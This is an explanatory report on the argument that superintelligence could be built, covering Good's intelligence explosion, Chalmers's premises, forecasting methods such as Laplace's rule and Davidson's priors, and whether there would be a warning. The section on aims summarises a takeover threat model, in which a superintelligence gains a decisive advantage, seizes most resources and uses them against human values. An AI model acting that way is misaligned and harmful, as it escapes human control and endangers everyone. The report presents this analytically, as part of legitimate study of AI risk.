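# The Argument That Superintelligence Could Be Built, and the Case for Taking It Seriously Before It Exists

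## The argument and its terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work of interest, including science, engineering, planning, persuasion and social judgement. Since the 1960s, a number of mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that people could build one, that its effects on the world could be massive and rapid, and that the prospect deserves attention before anyone succeeds. Alan Turing had raised the worry earlier, warning in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do (quoted in Yorick Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, 2019). Later writers took up the reasoning of the statistician I. J. Good.

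Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

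The middle step of Good's argument is close to pure logic. A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines, because design is an intellectual activity. The steps before and after it are less secure. Good's definition assumes the first such machine without showing that anyone can build it, and an explosion requires a long series of improvements, while the definition implies only one. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), explains how the series is supposed to continue. If people designed the first machine, and that machine can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, then it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on. Each round works only if a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.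 Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial in the argument.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute even more to the next ones. An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement can happen without an explosion if each round brings a smaller gain than the last. Writers differ on how far capabilities must rise in an explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes AI capabilities climbing rapidly to well past human performance, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe them ending far beyond those of biological humanity as a whole. Older works often call an intelligence explosion "the singularity".

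### What counts as a superintelligence

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI", or human-level AI, is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+", or greater-than-human AI, is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is far beyond that, say by as much as the most intelligent human is beyond a mouse. The gap between the first two levels is wider than their names suggest. Good's loop requires a machine that is better than its makers at designing AI, and a machine that had only just reached human level might be no help at all, since an average human cannot design an AI system.

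The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect far cleverer than the most gifted people in almost every field. He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. He left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. Chalmers similarly proposes to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour, arguing that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. His definition emphasises distance along a scale of intelligence, while Bostrom's emphasises breadth across fields.

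*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, contends that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* shifts between three meanings of "intelligence": the full set of human mental abilities, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. The shift matters most for self-improvement. If "intelligence" means the full set, a superintelligence is sure to be good at building AI, since that is one of the abilities. But growth in proportion to present intelligence makes sense only for a single quantity, and a set of abilities may contain no such quantity.

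Chalmers restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version assumes that there is some capacity, G, such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with G, and that people can create systems with more G than they have themselves. It also assumes that some other capacity people care about, H, rises when G rises far enough. Programming ability might serve as G and scientific reasoning as H. This answers the charge of equivocation, but someone still has to show empirically that a capacity like G exists and that the capacities people care about rise with it. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

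Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on work that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. Bostrom expects that any of the three could eventually produce the other two.

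Three test cases show where the boundaries fall. The easiest is a chess engine. The best engines easily beat every human player, but they are not superintelligences because they only play chess. An engine also could not start Good's loop, because it surpasses people at chess rather than at designing machines, and nothing it does on the board makes the next engine better.

A large company is harder to classify, because it can design an airliner, which no individual can. Bostrom (in the 1998 paper) still excludes companies and the scientific community. He writes that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". *Superintelligence 5* adds that organisations can be slow. If someone steals chewing gum from a branch of the retailer Target, an employee can react at once,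 but that is one human being reacting. The organisation's own procedures and incentives may have taken months or years to work out. Companies come nearest to the collective form of superintelligence, and AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* allows that they are superintelligent in a limited sense. The definition in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* excludes them because it requires performance that vastly outstrips "any current cognitive system", which includes today's companies.

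Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents, and he thinks the risk of a robot takeover is very small. He may be right that a corporation is an intelligent agent, but superintelligence is a much higher bar. People can't assume they know what living alongside a superintelligence is like just because they have lived alongside companies for centuries.

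The last case is a human mind run a thousand times faster, perhaps as a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. It would do a thousand years of thinking in one year, and a cup falling from a table would seem to take six or seven minutes to reach the floor. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints Bostrom's own illustration, in which an emulation running ten thousand times faster reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom counts such an emulation as the simplest example of a speed superintelligence, but Chalmers stipulates that more speed with no other change does not increase intelligence.

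The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the fast mind "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. His question separates two meanings of "exceeds." The fast mind far exceeds every human on tasks limited by thinking time, and that may be all that matters for its effects on the world in a given year. But it is no better than the person it was copied from at problems that person could never have solved, even with unlimited time.

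Politicians use the term more loosely. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the word to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. That would include human-level AI, which is two levels below Chalmers's AI++. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* sets a slightly higher bar, at systems that exceed humans in most domains. The same article reports that President Trump has told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, which would extend the term even to narrow systems such as spam filters.

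### The six steps

The full case has six steps. Chalmers supplied and named the first three. He phrased them as predictions, but this report states them as claims about what people and machines can do. The last three explain why the possibility that a superintelligent machine could be built is a reason to pay attention now.

1. Equivalence: people can build human-level AI.
2. Extension: people can push the methods that yield human-level AI past the human level, to greater-than-human AI.
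3. Amplification: greater-than-human AI can lead on to superintelligence, because better systems build better systems.
4. Impact: a superintelligence would have massive effects on the world.
5. Speed: once those effects begin, they could arrive faster than society can prepare.
6. Practical conclusion: the possibility deserves serious attention now, although no superintelligence exists.

Equivalence, extension and amplification are successive steps, and each depends on the one before, so doubts about them compound. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones do should give all three together about a 51 percent chance. At 50 percent per step, the combined chance is 12.5 percent.

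Some steps in the argument can be bypassed. Chalmers points out that people might enhance human brains instead of first building human-level machines, and that a system well below the human level overall could in principle begin the recursion, provided it could design a better successor. If amplification proved weak, people could still keep improving greater-than-human systems themselves, only more slowly. Equivalence is harder to do without, because if some large part of human thought were beyond any machine, no machine could surpass people in virtually everything.

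The impact premise is a conditional claim about what would happen if superintelligence existed. It doesn't depend on the chain, and it could be true even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Good held an early form of it when he wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". The speed premise, that these effects would come quickly, presupposes the impact premise. It also gets much of its support from amplification, because a loop that shortens with each round leaves less and less warning. But the effects could be fast even if amplification were slow. People might take fifty years to reach superintelligence and then put it to work everywhere within a year.

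The practical conclusion draws on all five of the other steps, but none of them has to be certain. Chalmers argues that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion is reason enough to think about what form it might take and whether anyone can influence the outcome. The speed premise is the reason for the word "now" in the conclusion, since it would be sensible to wait for the effects to begin if they were sure to come slowly.

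### Possible, buildable, likely, near

People who argue about superintelligence are often defending or attacking different claims. One is that superintelligence is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature rules it out. Another is that people could build it with the abilities and resources they have or will have. A third is that they probably will, and a fourth is that they will do so soon.

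Each of these claims could be false even if the weaker ones are true. Chalmers thinks that physics sets some limit on intelligence but sees little reason to suppose that human brains are close to it, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. An opponent could agree and still hold that human ingenuity falls just short of creating human-level intelligence, a position Chalmers mentions and finds implausible. Someone else might think that people could build a superintelligence but will have the sense not to.

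Chalmers shows that one can make the rest of the argument without claiming that superintelligence is near. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. In his premises, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Good, by contrast, thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His forecast was wrong, but that is little evidence against the physical possibility of such a machine.

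The equivalence, extension and amplification premises are claims about what people, and then their machines, could build. To reach a conclusion about what they will build, Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise. He assumes that anyone with a capacity will use it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, and he names three kinds.

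- Disaster: a nuclear war, for example, might set technology back enormously.
- Disinclination: people might lose the wish to go on as the event drew near. Greater-than-human systems might also decline to make successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they saw that successors were not in their interest.
- Prevention: governments or others might stop the work by legal, financial or military means.

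Chalmers uses "defeater" in a narrow sense. If the term covered everything that could prevent a superintelligence, his conclusion would amount to little more than "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it". If each gain in intelligence yielded a smaller gain in the next generation until progress stopped, the amplification premise would be false, but this would not count as a defeater. Shortages of energy or money are a borderline case, as he admits, because one can describe them either as unfavourable circumstances or as a lack of capacity.

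Chalmers considers failures of motivation, which for him include active prevention, the most likely defeaters, though he thinks it far from obvious that there will be any. Vinge did not believe in them. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. If he was right, an argument that superintelligence could be built is also an argument that it will be. When Chalmers discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, their consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent greater-than-human AI, for fear that a foreign power would then create it first.

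The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. So far, this is what Vinge would have predicted. His argument from competition is strongest against a ban by a single country. He believed the work would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it, but competition alone does not establish that. Whether the work would continue also depends on how much money and equipment it takes and how easily governments could detect it.

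### The question of aims

None of the six steps concerns what a superintelligence would want. Good infers ability at design from ability at everything, and the inference holds whether the machine is kindly or murderous. In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His famous line about the last invention also includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers omits this condition when he quotes the line, but Vinge keeps it.

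The impact premise is just as neutral. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the potential benefits of an intelligence explosion, and the end of the human race among the dangers. He declines to say whether it would be good or bad overall.

The conclusion that a superintelligence would be hostile, or simply dangerous, requires more premises than the claim that one could be built. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* lists them separately in its reconstruction of the argument in Bostrom's book. The first is that someone is likely to develop superintelligence within decades to centuries. The others are that some such system would probably gain an advantage no earthly power could resist, that it would use this advantage to take control of most of the resources within reach, and that it would probably use those resources in ways that conflict with human values.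 A reader can accept the first premise and reject any of the others. Likewise, confidence that a superintelligence would be benevolent is no reason to doubt that people could build one.

The six steps do depend on a system's aims at one point. Amplification requires a greater-than-human system to actually make a successor, and a system that preferred not to would halt the loop. Chalmers notes the possible reply that a single system that greatly values creating better ones would be enough. He thinks this may well be correct if that system comes first. If other greater-than-human systems already exist, they may be able to hold it back.

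## What the absence of superintelligence so far shows

No superintelligence exists as of December 2026. Sceptics treat this as evidence against the argument, since Good published it in 1965 and people have been trying to build thinking machines for about seventy years. The strength of this evidence depends on what exactly is missing and how early anyone should have expected it.

### What is missing in December 2026

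On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all four of his machine checks finished without errors the next day, including one that used a second, independently written proof checker.

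According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that involved some mathematics he had not mastered. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said that no human fully understands the proof yet.

AI does much worse at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3 percent for that model, the company's most capable on general release, up from 17.9 percent for the previous version, Fable 5.1. Scores are rising quickly, but the professional still did better on more than half of the projects.

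*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good research proposal from a poor one. AI safety researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored them again. The test used 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly ahead, drawn from the scores the researchers were most confident about. Another researcher would pick the better proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, which is 50 percent.

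A commenter on the forum LessWrong reasonably asked whether the comparison in *TASTE* was fair, since the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements and the models could not. The researchers' agreement was only 53 percent before the discussions. The test also rewards agreement with humans, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Still, a superintelligence should be able to predict which proposals experienced people will clearly prefer, and a score near chance suggests that the models mostly can't.

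A superintelligence has to far exceed the best humans, and do so in virtually all cognitive work. The Riemann proof comes close to meeting the first requirement in mathematics, because mathematicians had failed to find one for 167 years, although a human chose the approach. No AI system comes close to meeting the second. The Remote Labor Index compares models with working professionals rather than the best in the world, and the models still usually lose. In November 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI said that its new GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the model solves extremely hard problems, but reports that it also has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

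It is harder to say whether human-level AI is also absent. An average person could not complete most professional freelance projects or judge AI safety proposals, so low scores on those tests don't show that the models are below average. But most people can usually tell what their boss is asking for, so a low score on that would count as evidence that a model is below average.

These results also come from different systems. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, Fable 5 took the TASTE test, and Fable 5.2 did the freelance work. AI companies may have better models than the ones they have released, so we can say only that no publicly known system meets the definition.

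### When absence counts as evidence

The absence of superintelligence so far is evidence that people can't build it only to the extent that we would expect them to have built it by now if they could. If a bus is due at noon, an empty road at two o'clock is good reason to think the service has been cancelled, but an empty road at eleven is not. Let q be the chance that people would have built a superintelligence by December 2026 if they are able to build one at all. The chance of seeing none today is then 1 − q if they are able and 1 if they are not, so by Bayes' rule, the absence multiplies the odds that superintelligence is buildable by 1 − q.

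Suppose someone starts at even odds that superintelligence could be built, and let q be the probability that it would exist by now if it could. Its absence lowers their probability from 50 percent to about 49 percent if q is 5 percent, and to about 9 percent if q is 90 percent. Good, who expected success within decades, would have had to lower his estimate considerably, while Chalmers, who expected a much longer wait, would hardly have to change his.

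El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody has observed sustained recursive self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that this requires a Bayesian update towards scepticism about a near-term catastrophe. But Good's argument predicts an intelligence explosion only once some machine is better than people at designing machines. No such machine has existed, so both Good and his critics should have expected no explosion so far.

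The figure of sixty years also makes the effort look more evenly spread than it was. By El Louadi's own figures, annual spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. His stronger evidence comes from attempts to make systems improve themselves, which he reports produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. Those results bear directly on the amplification premise, though they only run to November 2025.

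### Putting a number on seventy years of failure

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also applies to an unbroken run of failures.

We can treat each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and assume at the start that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n for a given p, and 1/(n + 1) averaged over all values of p. Likewise, the average chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance of m more failures after n failures, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

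Researchers usually date the field of AI from a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, 70 years ago. The rule gives a 20/91 chance, or about 22 percent, that superintelligence will be built in the next 20 years, and even odds that it will be built in the next 71.

This calculation ignores how hard the task is. It gives the same 22 percent for human-level AI, superintelligence and anything else that AI researchers have tried and failed to do every year since 1956. It also depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Counting from the first written records, about 5,000 years ago, gives 20/5,021, or 0.4 percent. Counting from the first members of our species, about 300,000 years ago, gives roughly 1 in 15,000. But for nearly all of that time nobody was trying to build a thinking machine or had a computer to build it with, so those years of "failure" provide almost no information.

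Counting research effort moves the estimate the other way. When the number of trials is large, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success at roughly the number of future trials divided by all trials, past and future. If researchers put in as many years of work over the next 20 years as they have since 1956, the chance is about one half. If they put in three times as many, it is about three quarters. Compute, the computing power that AI developers use, has grown so fast that counting every unit of it as a trial would make success in the next 20 years almost certain. Counting each doubling as one trial is more cautious. With an illustrative 30 doublings in the past and 10 to come, the rule gives 10/41, or 24 percent.

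Davidson (2021) developed this approach for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. This is a higher bar than Chalmers's human-level AI but a lower one than superintelligence. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956 and were told each year only how much research and computing power there was, and that AGI had not arrived.

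Davidson's main complaint about Laplace's rule is that it gives a 50 percent chance of success on the first trial. In 1956 it would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 10/11, or 91 percent. Davidson replaced the 50 percent with a first-trial probability that the user chooses. If that probability is 1/X, then under his preferred settings the chance of success in the next m years after n years of failure is m/(X − 1 + n + m). Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. The table applies the formula to two 20-year periods, starting in 1956 and 2026.

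| First-trial probability | Chance of success in 20 years, as of 1956 | Chance of success in 20 years, as of 2026, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 95% | 22% |
| 1/100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Seventy years of failure should sharply lower expectations for anyone who began with Laplace's assumption, but they change almost nothing for someone who thought in 1956 that the job would probably take centuries. Similarly, in Davidson's framework, a probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5 percent comes mainly from having expected, before AI research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

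Davidson favoured first-trial probabilities between 1/1,000 and 1/100. He chose them by looking at broader classes of technology, such as ambitious but feasible ones that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. With his central settings, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent if he counted trials by calendar year, 8 percent if he counted them by growth in researchers' total working time, and 15 percent if he counted them by growth in compute. The last two are higher because he expected research and computing to grow quickly, so each year would contain more trials. Combining these methods, with some weight on AGI being impossible, he arrived at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other settings he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

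One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's model, rejected the whole approach. The reader commented that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that governs all the later ones. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection. He argues that trials are only a convenient way of spreading probability over the total effort AGI might need, and that a different framework with similar inputs would give similar results. That answers the worry about trials, but he still has to choose the first-trial probability by judgement, as he admits.

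Davidson's estimate is now mainly of historical interest. He designed it as a starting point and deliberately left out evidence about how close machines are to the goal. Anyone who relied on it alone in December 2026 would be ignoring both the Riemann proof and the models' failures at freelance work.

### Moonshine and fusion power

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his later account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he realised that neutrons might set off a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced one in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

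Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction but could not find an element that would work. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, to suggest withdrawing it. That same month, chemists in Berlin found evidence of uranium fission, which made a chain reaction possible. Five years of failure had misled Szilard because he had been testing the wrong elements.

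People who expect superintelligence like this story, but plenty of stories point the other way. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades. More than seventy years later, no commercial power station runs on it. Inventors have spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines, and none has worked.

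Fusion power and perpetual motion machines are absent for different reasons. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, and they would reject it even if nobody had ever tried to build such a machine. Fusion is possible, since it powers the sun, but Bhabha underestimated how hard the engineering would be. Superintelligence looks more like fusion, because no known law of nature rules it out. However, it has no existing example comparable to the sun, since human brains show only that human-level intelligence is possible and nobody has seen anything far above it.

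These cases don't show how often ambitious technologies succeed, because people remember Rutherford for being so wrong. A fair count would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. A reader commenting on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* suggested some candidates, pointing out that Davidson's method should work equally well for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, accurate forecasting more than ten years ahead, and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Anyone who thinks an 8 percent chance by 2036 is too high for those technologies needs another reason to accept it for AGI.

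### The record of forecasts

Chalmers collected four well-known forecasts, each of a slightly different event:

- Good (1965) predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicted a singularity by 2021.
- Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.
- Ray Kurzweil (2005), an inventor and futurist, predicted human-level AI by 2030.

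The first two forecasts were wrong. The other two still have about four years to run.

These misses are good evidence against the methods behind them. Yudkowsky's forecast extrapolated trends in computer hardware, and he had dropped both the date and the argument by the time Chalmers wrote. Chalmers thought the bottleneck was software, which is hard to predict from hardware trends. Kurzweil relied on estimates of when people could emulate an entire human brain, and Chalmers's impression was that most neuroscientists thought those estimates were too optimistic. If Kurzweil's date turns out to be right, his reasoning will probably still have been wrong, since the systems of 2026 are not brain emulations.

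A forecast that stays at twenty years isn't always mistaken, despite the common complaint that superintelligence, like fusion, is always twenty years away. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it comes up 1. Before every roll, including the last, the correct forecast is that it will take 20 more rolls on average. But this works only because the odds of a die are known. Nobody knows the yearly odds of superintelligence, so each year without it should make forecasters think the odds are a little lower than they had supposed. A forecaster who says "twenty years" in every decade needs to point to some sign of progress that makes up for the time lost.

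Surveys of AI researchers depend less on one person's enthusiasm, but their results can vary too much with the wording of the question to be precise forecasts. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), cites a survey in which the median top-cited AI researcher gave a 50 percent chance of human-level intelligence by 2050. In a 2016 survey, the typical answer was either 44 years or 121, depending on how the organisers asked the question. According to another comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the people who gave the longer figure had first been asked when machines would take over a series of specific occupations, and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent.

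Some recent forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved until 2035. In October 2026, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested that humans and AI might prove it by 2050. It was proved the next month. An OpenAI model had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, earlier in October. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, had never expected to see even that in his lifetime.

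The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar mistake. It spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168.

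These recent misses don't cancel out the older ones, because they concern single abilities with clear tests, while Good and Yudkowsky were forecasting machines that could do everything. Journalists are also more likely to report a surprise than a forecast that came true. Together, the misses justify wide uncertainty about dates, in both directions, but they are little help in deciding whether people can build a superintelligence at all.

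### Whether there would be a warning

Yudkowsky's essay argues against the reasoning that superintelligence must be far off because no obvious sign of it has come. Many people would give the absence of superintelligence more weight if they could count on such a sign before it arrived.

He starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. People try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so everyone in the group sees others who look calm.

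Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt about the fire. Smoke seeping under a door is a more reliable sign of fire than an alarm is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that no event will do the same for AGI. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the most advanced researchers know, and to everyone else it may seem decades away until shortly before it happens. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprints his conclusion that people who wait for a clear signal will at best act too late to help much, and in the average case won't act until it is essentially over.

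If Yudkowsky is right, the lack of an alarm is no reason to think there is plenty of time before AGI. It isn't a sign that AGI is close either, because there would also be no alarm if AGI were a century away.

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, disagrees with Yudkowsky and expects warning signs, which he compares to canaries collapsing in a coal mine. A response on the EA Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, points out that these signs help only if there is ample time between them and AGI. If superintelligence came very soon after human-level AI, a warning that human-level AI was near might come too late.

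Other readers of Yudkowsky's essay questioned the analogy. One observed that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood, which suggests that a community could agree on a signal in advance and practise responding to it. Another replied that fires are common and people know what they look like, whereas nobody has seen an AGI arrive, so any alarm would be a guess. Experience with the board game Go supports the second reader. One commenter had listed victory at Go among the things that would happen shortly before the end, and became far more worried when a machine beat the best human players sooner than expected, but a decade later there is still no superintelligence.

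The hacking test only partly fits Yudkowsky's account. Less than a year beforehand, the professional evaluators who built the test did not foresee the result. But once it came, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded publicly, calling it "a significant step up in cyber-capability" and advising organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. That is close to a fire alarm for one particular ability. It was possible because hacking has a test with a clear pass mark, and there is no agreed test of that kind for general intelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill also shows that some politicians are willing to act publicly before there is such an alarm.

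### How much evidence the claim needs

Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion. He writes that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that people should give the "singularity hypothesis" very low credence until its supporters provide such evidence. He defines the hypothesis as a sustained period of accelerating growth in the general intelligence of self-improving machines, which ends with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He doesn't think it is enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that a few considerations favour it.

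Accelerating growth seldom lasts. Thorstad's example is a 1960 model that extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. The actual population this year is a little over eight billion. The example explains why he won't accept a rising curve as proof that the rise will continue. His detailed objections to rapid growth in machine intelligence bear on the amplification premise.

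Thorstad's standard applies much more strongly to the growth claim than to the claim that people could build a superintelligence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come meaningfully close to human intelligence, but doubts the explosive growth that is supposed to follow. Someone could reject the explosion entirely and still expect people to reach superintelligence after two centuries of ordinary engineering, because that expectation doesn't assume an unusual rate of growth.

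They would still be making a large claim, because superintelligence in Chalmers's sense is vastly more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and reaching it would be remarkable at any speed. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence for each step above the human level, where we have no examples.

What counts as extraordinary also depends on what people already know. Power from the atom was an extraordinary idea in 1933, but by the spring of 1939, after the discovery of fission, physicists could test it in a laboratory. Thorstad himself cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which more than half gave a probability above 40 percent to a weakened form of the intelligence explosion argument. Their opinions can't show that an explosion will happen, but they make it harder to dismiss the idea as so strange that its probability should start near zero.

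The equivalence premise is the much weaker claim that people can build a machine that does what human brains already do. Ordinary evidence about brains and computers is enough to judge it.

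## Whether machines can match human intelligence

Human brains already do everything that a human-level AI would have to do. Chalmers gives two arguments that people can therefore build such a machine. The first is that they could copy the brain, and the second is that they could deliberately produce intelligence, which evolution did without a plan.

### Copying a brain

The emulation argument has three premises:

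1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to natural laws. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and nothing in biology suggests that the brain is an exception. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, and an emulation reproduces a brain's behaviour, so a working emulation of an intelligent person would count as human-level AI almost by definition.

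People may never build a machine that matches human intelligence, but computing power probably isn't the main obstacle. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, report that simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second in very simple models, and about 1.2 million in a model with realistic electrical behaviour. A human brain has just under 100 billion neurons, so simulating a whole brain would take roughly 10^14 or 10^17 operations per second, depending on the model. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 managed 10^16, and later ones have passed 10^18. More detailed models would need thousands of times more computing power.

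Finding out what to simulate is harder, because it means discovering which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and which chemical details affect behaviour. Emulation is attractive because it doesn't require a theory of intelligence first, just as a craftsman could copy a watch gear by gear without knowing why it keeps time.

### What evolution shows

The evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
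2. If evolution did that, people can produce human-level AI.

Engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did, because they can plan ahead. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aeroplanes.

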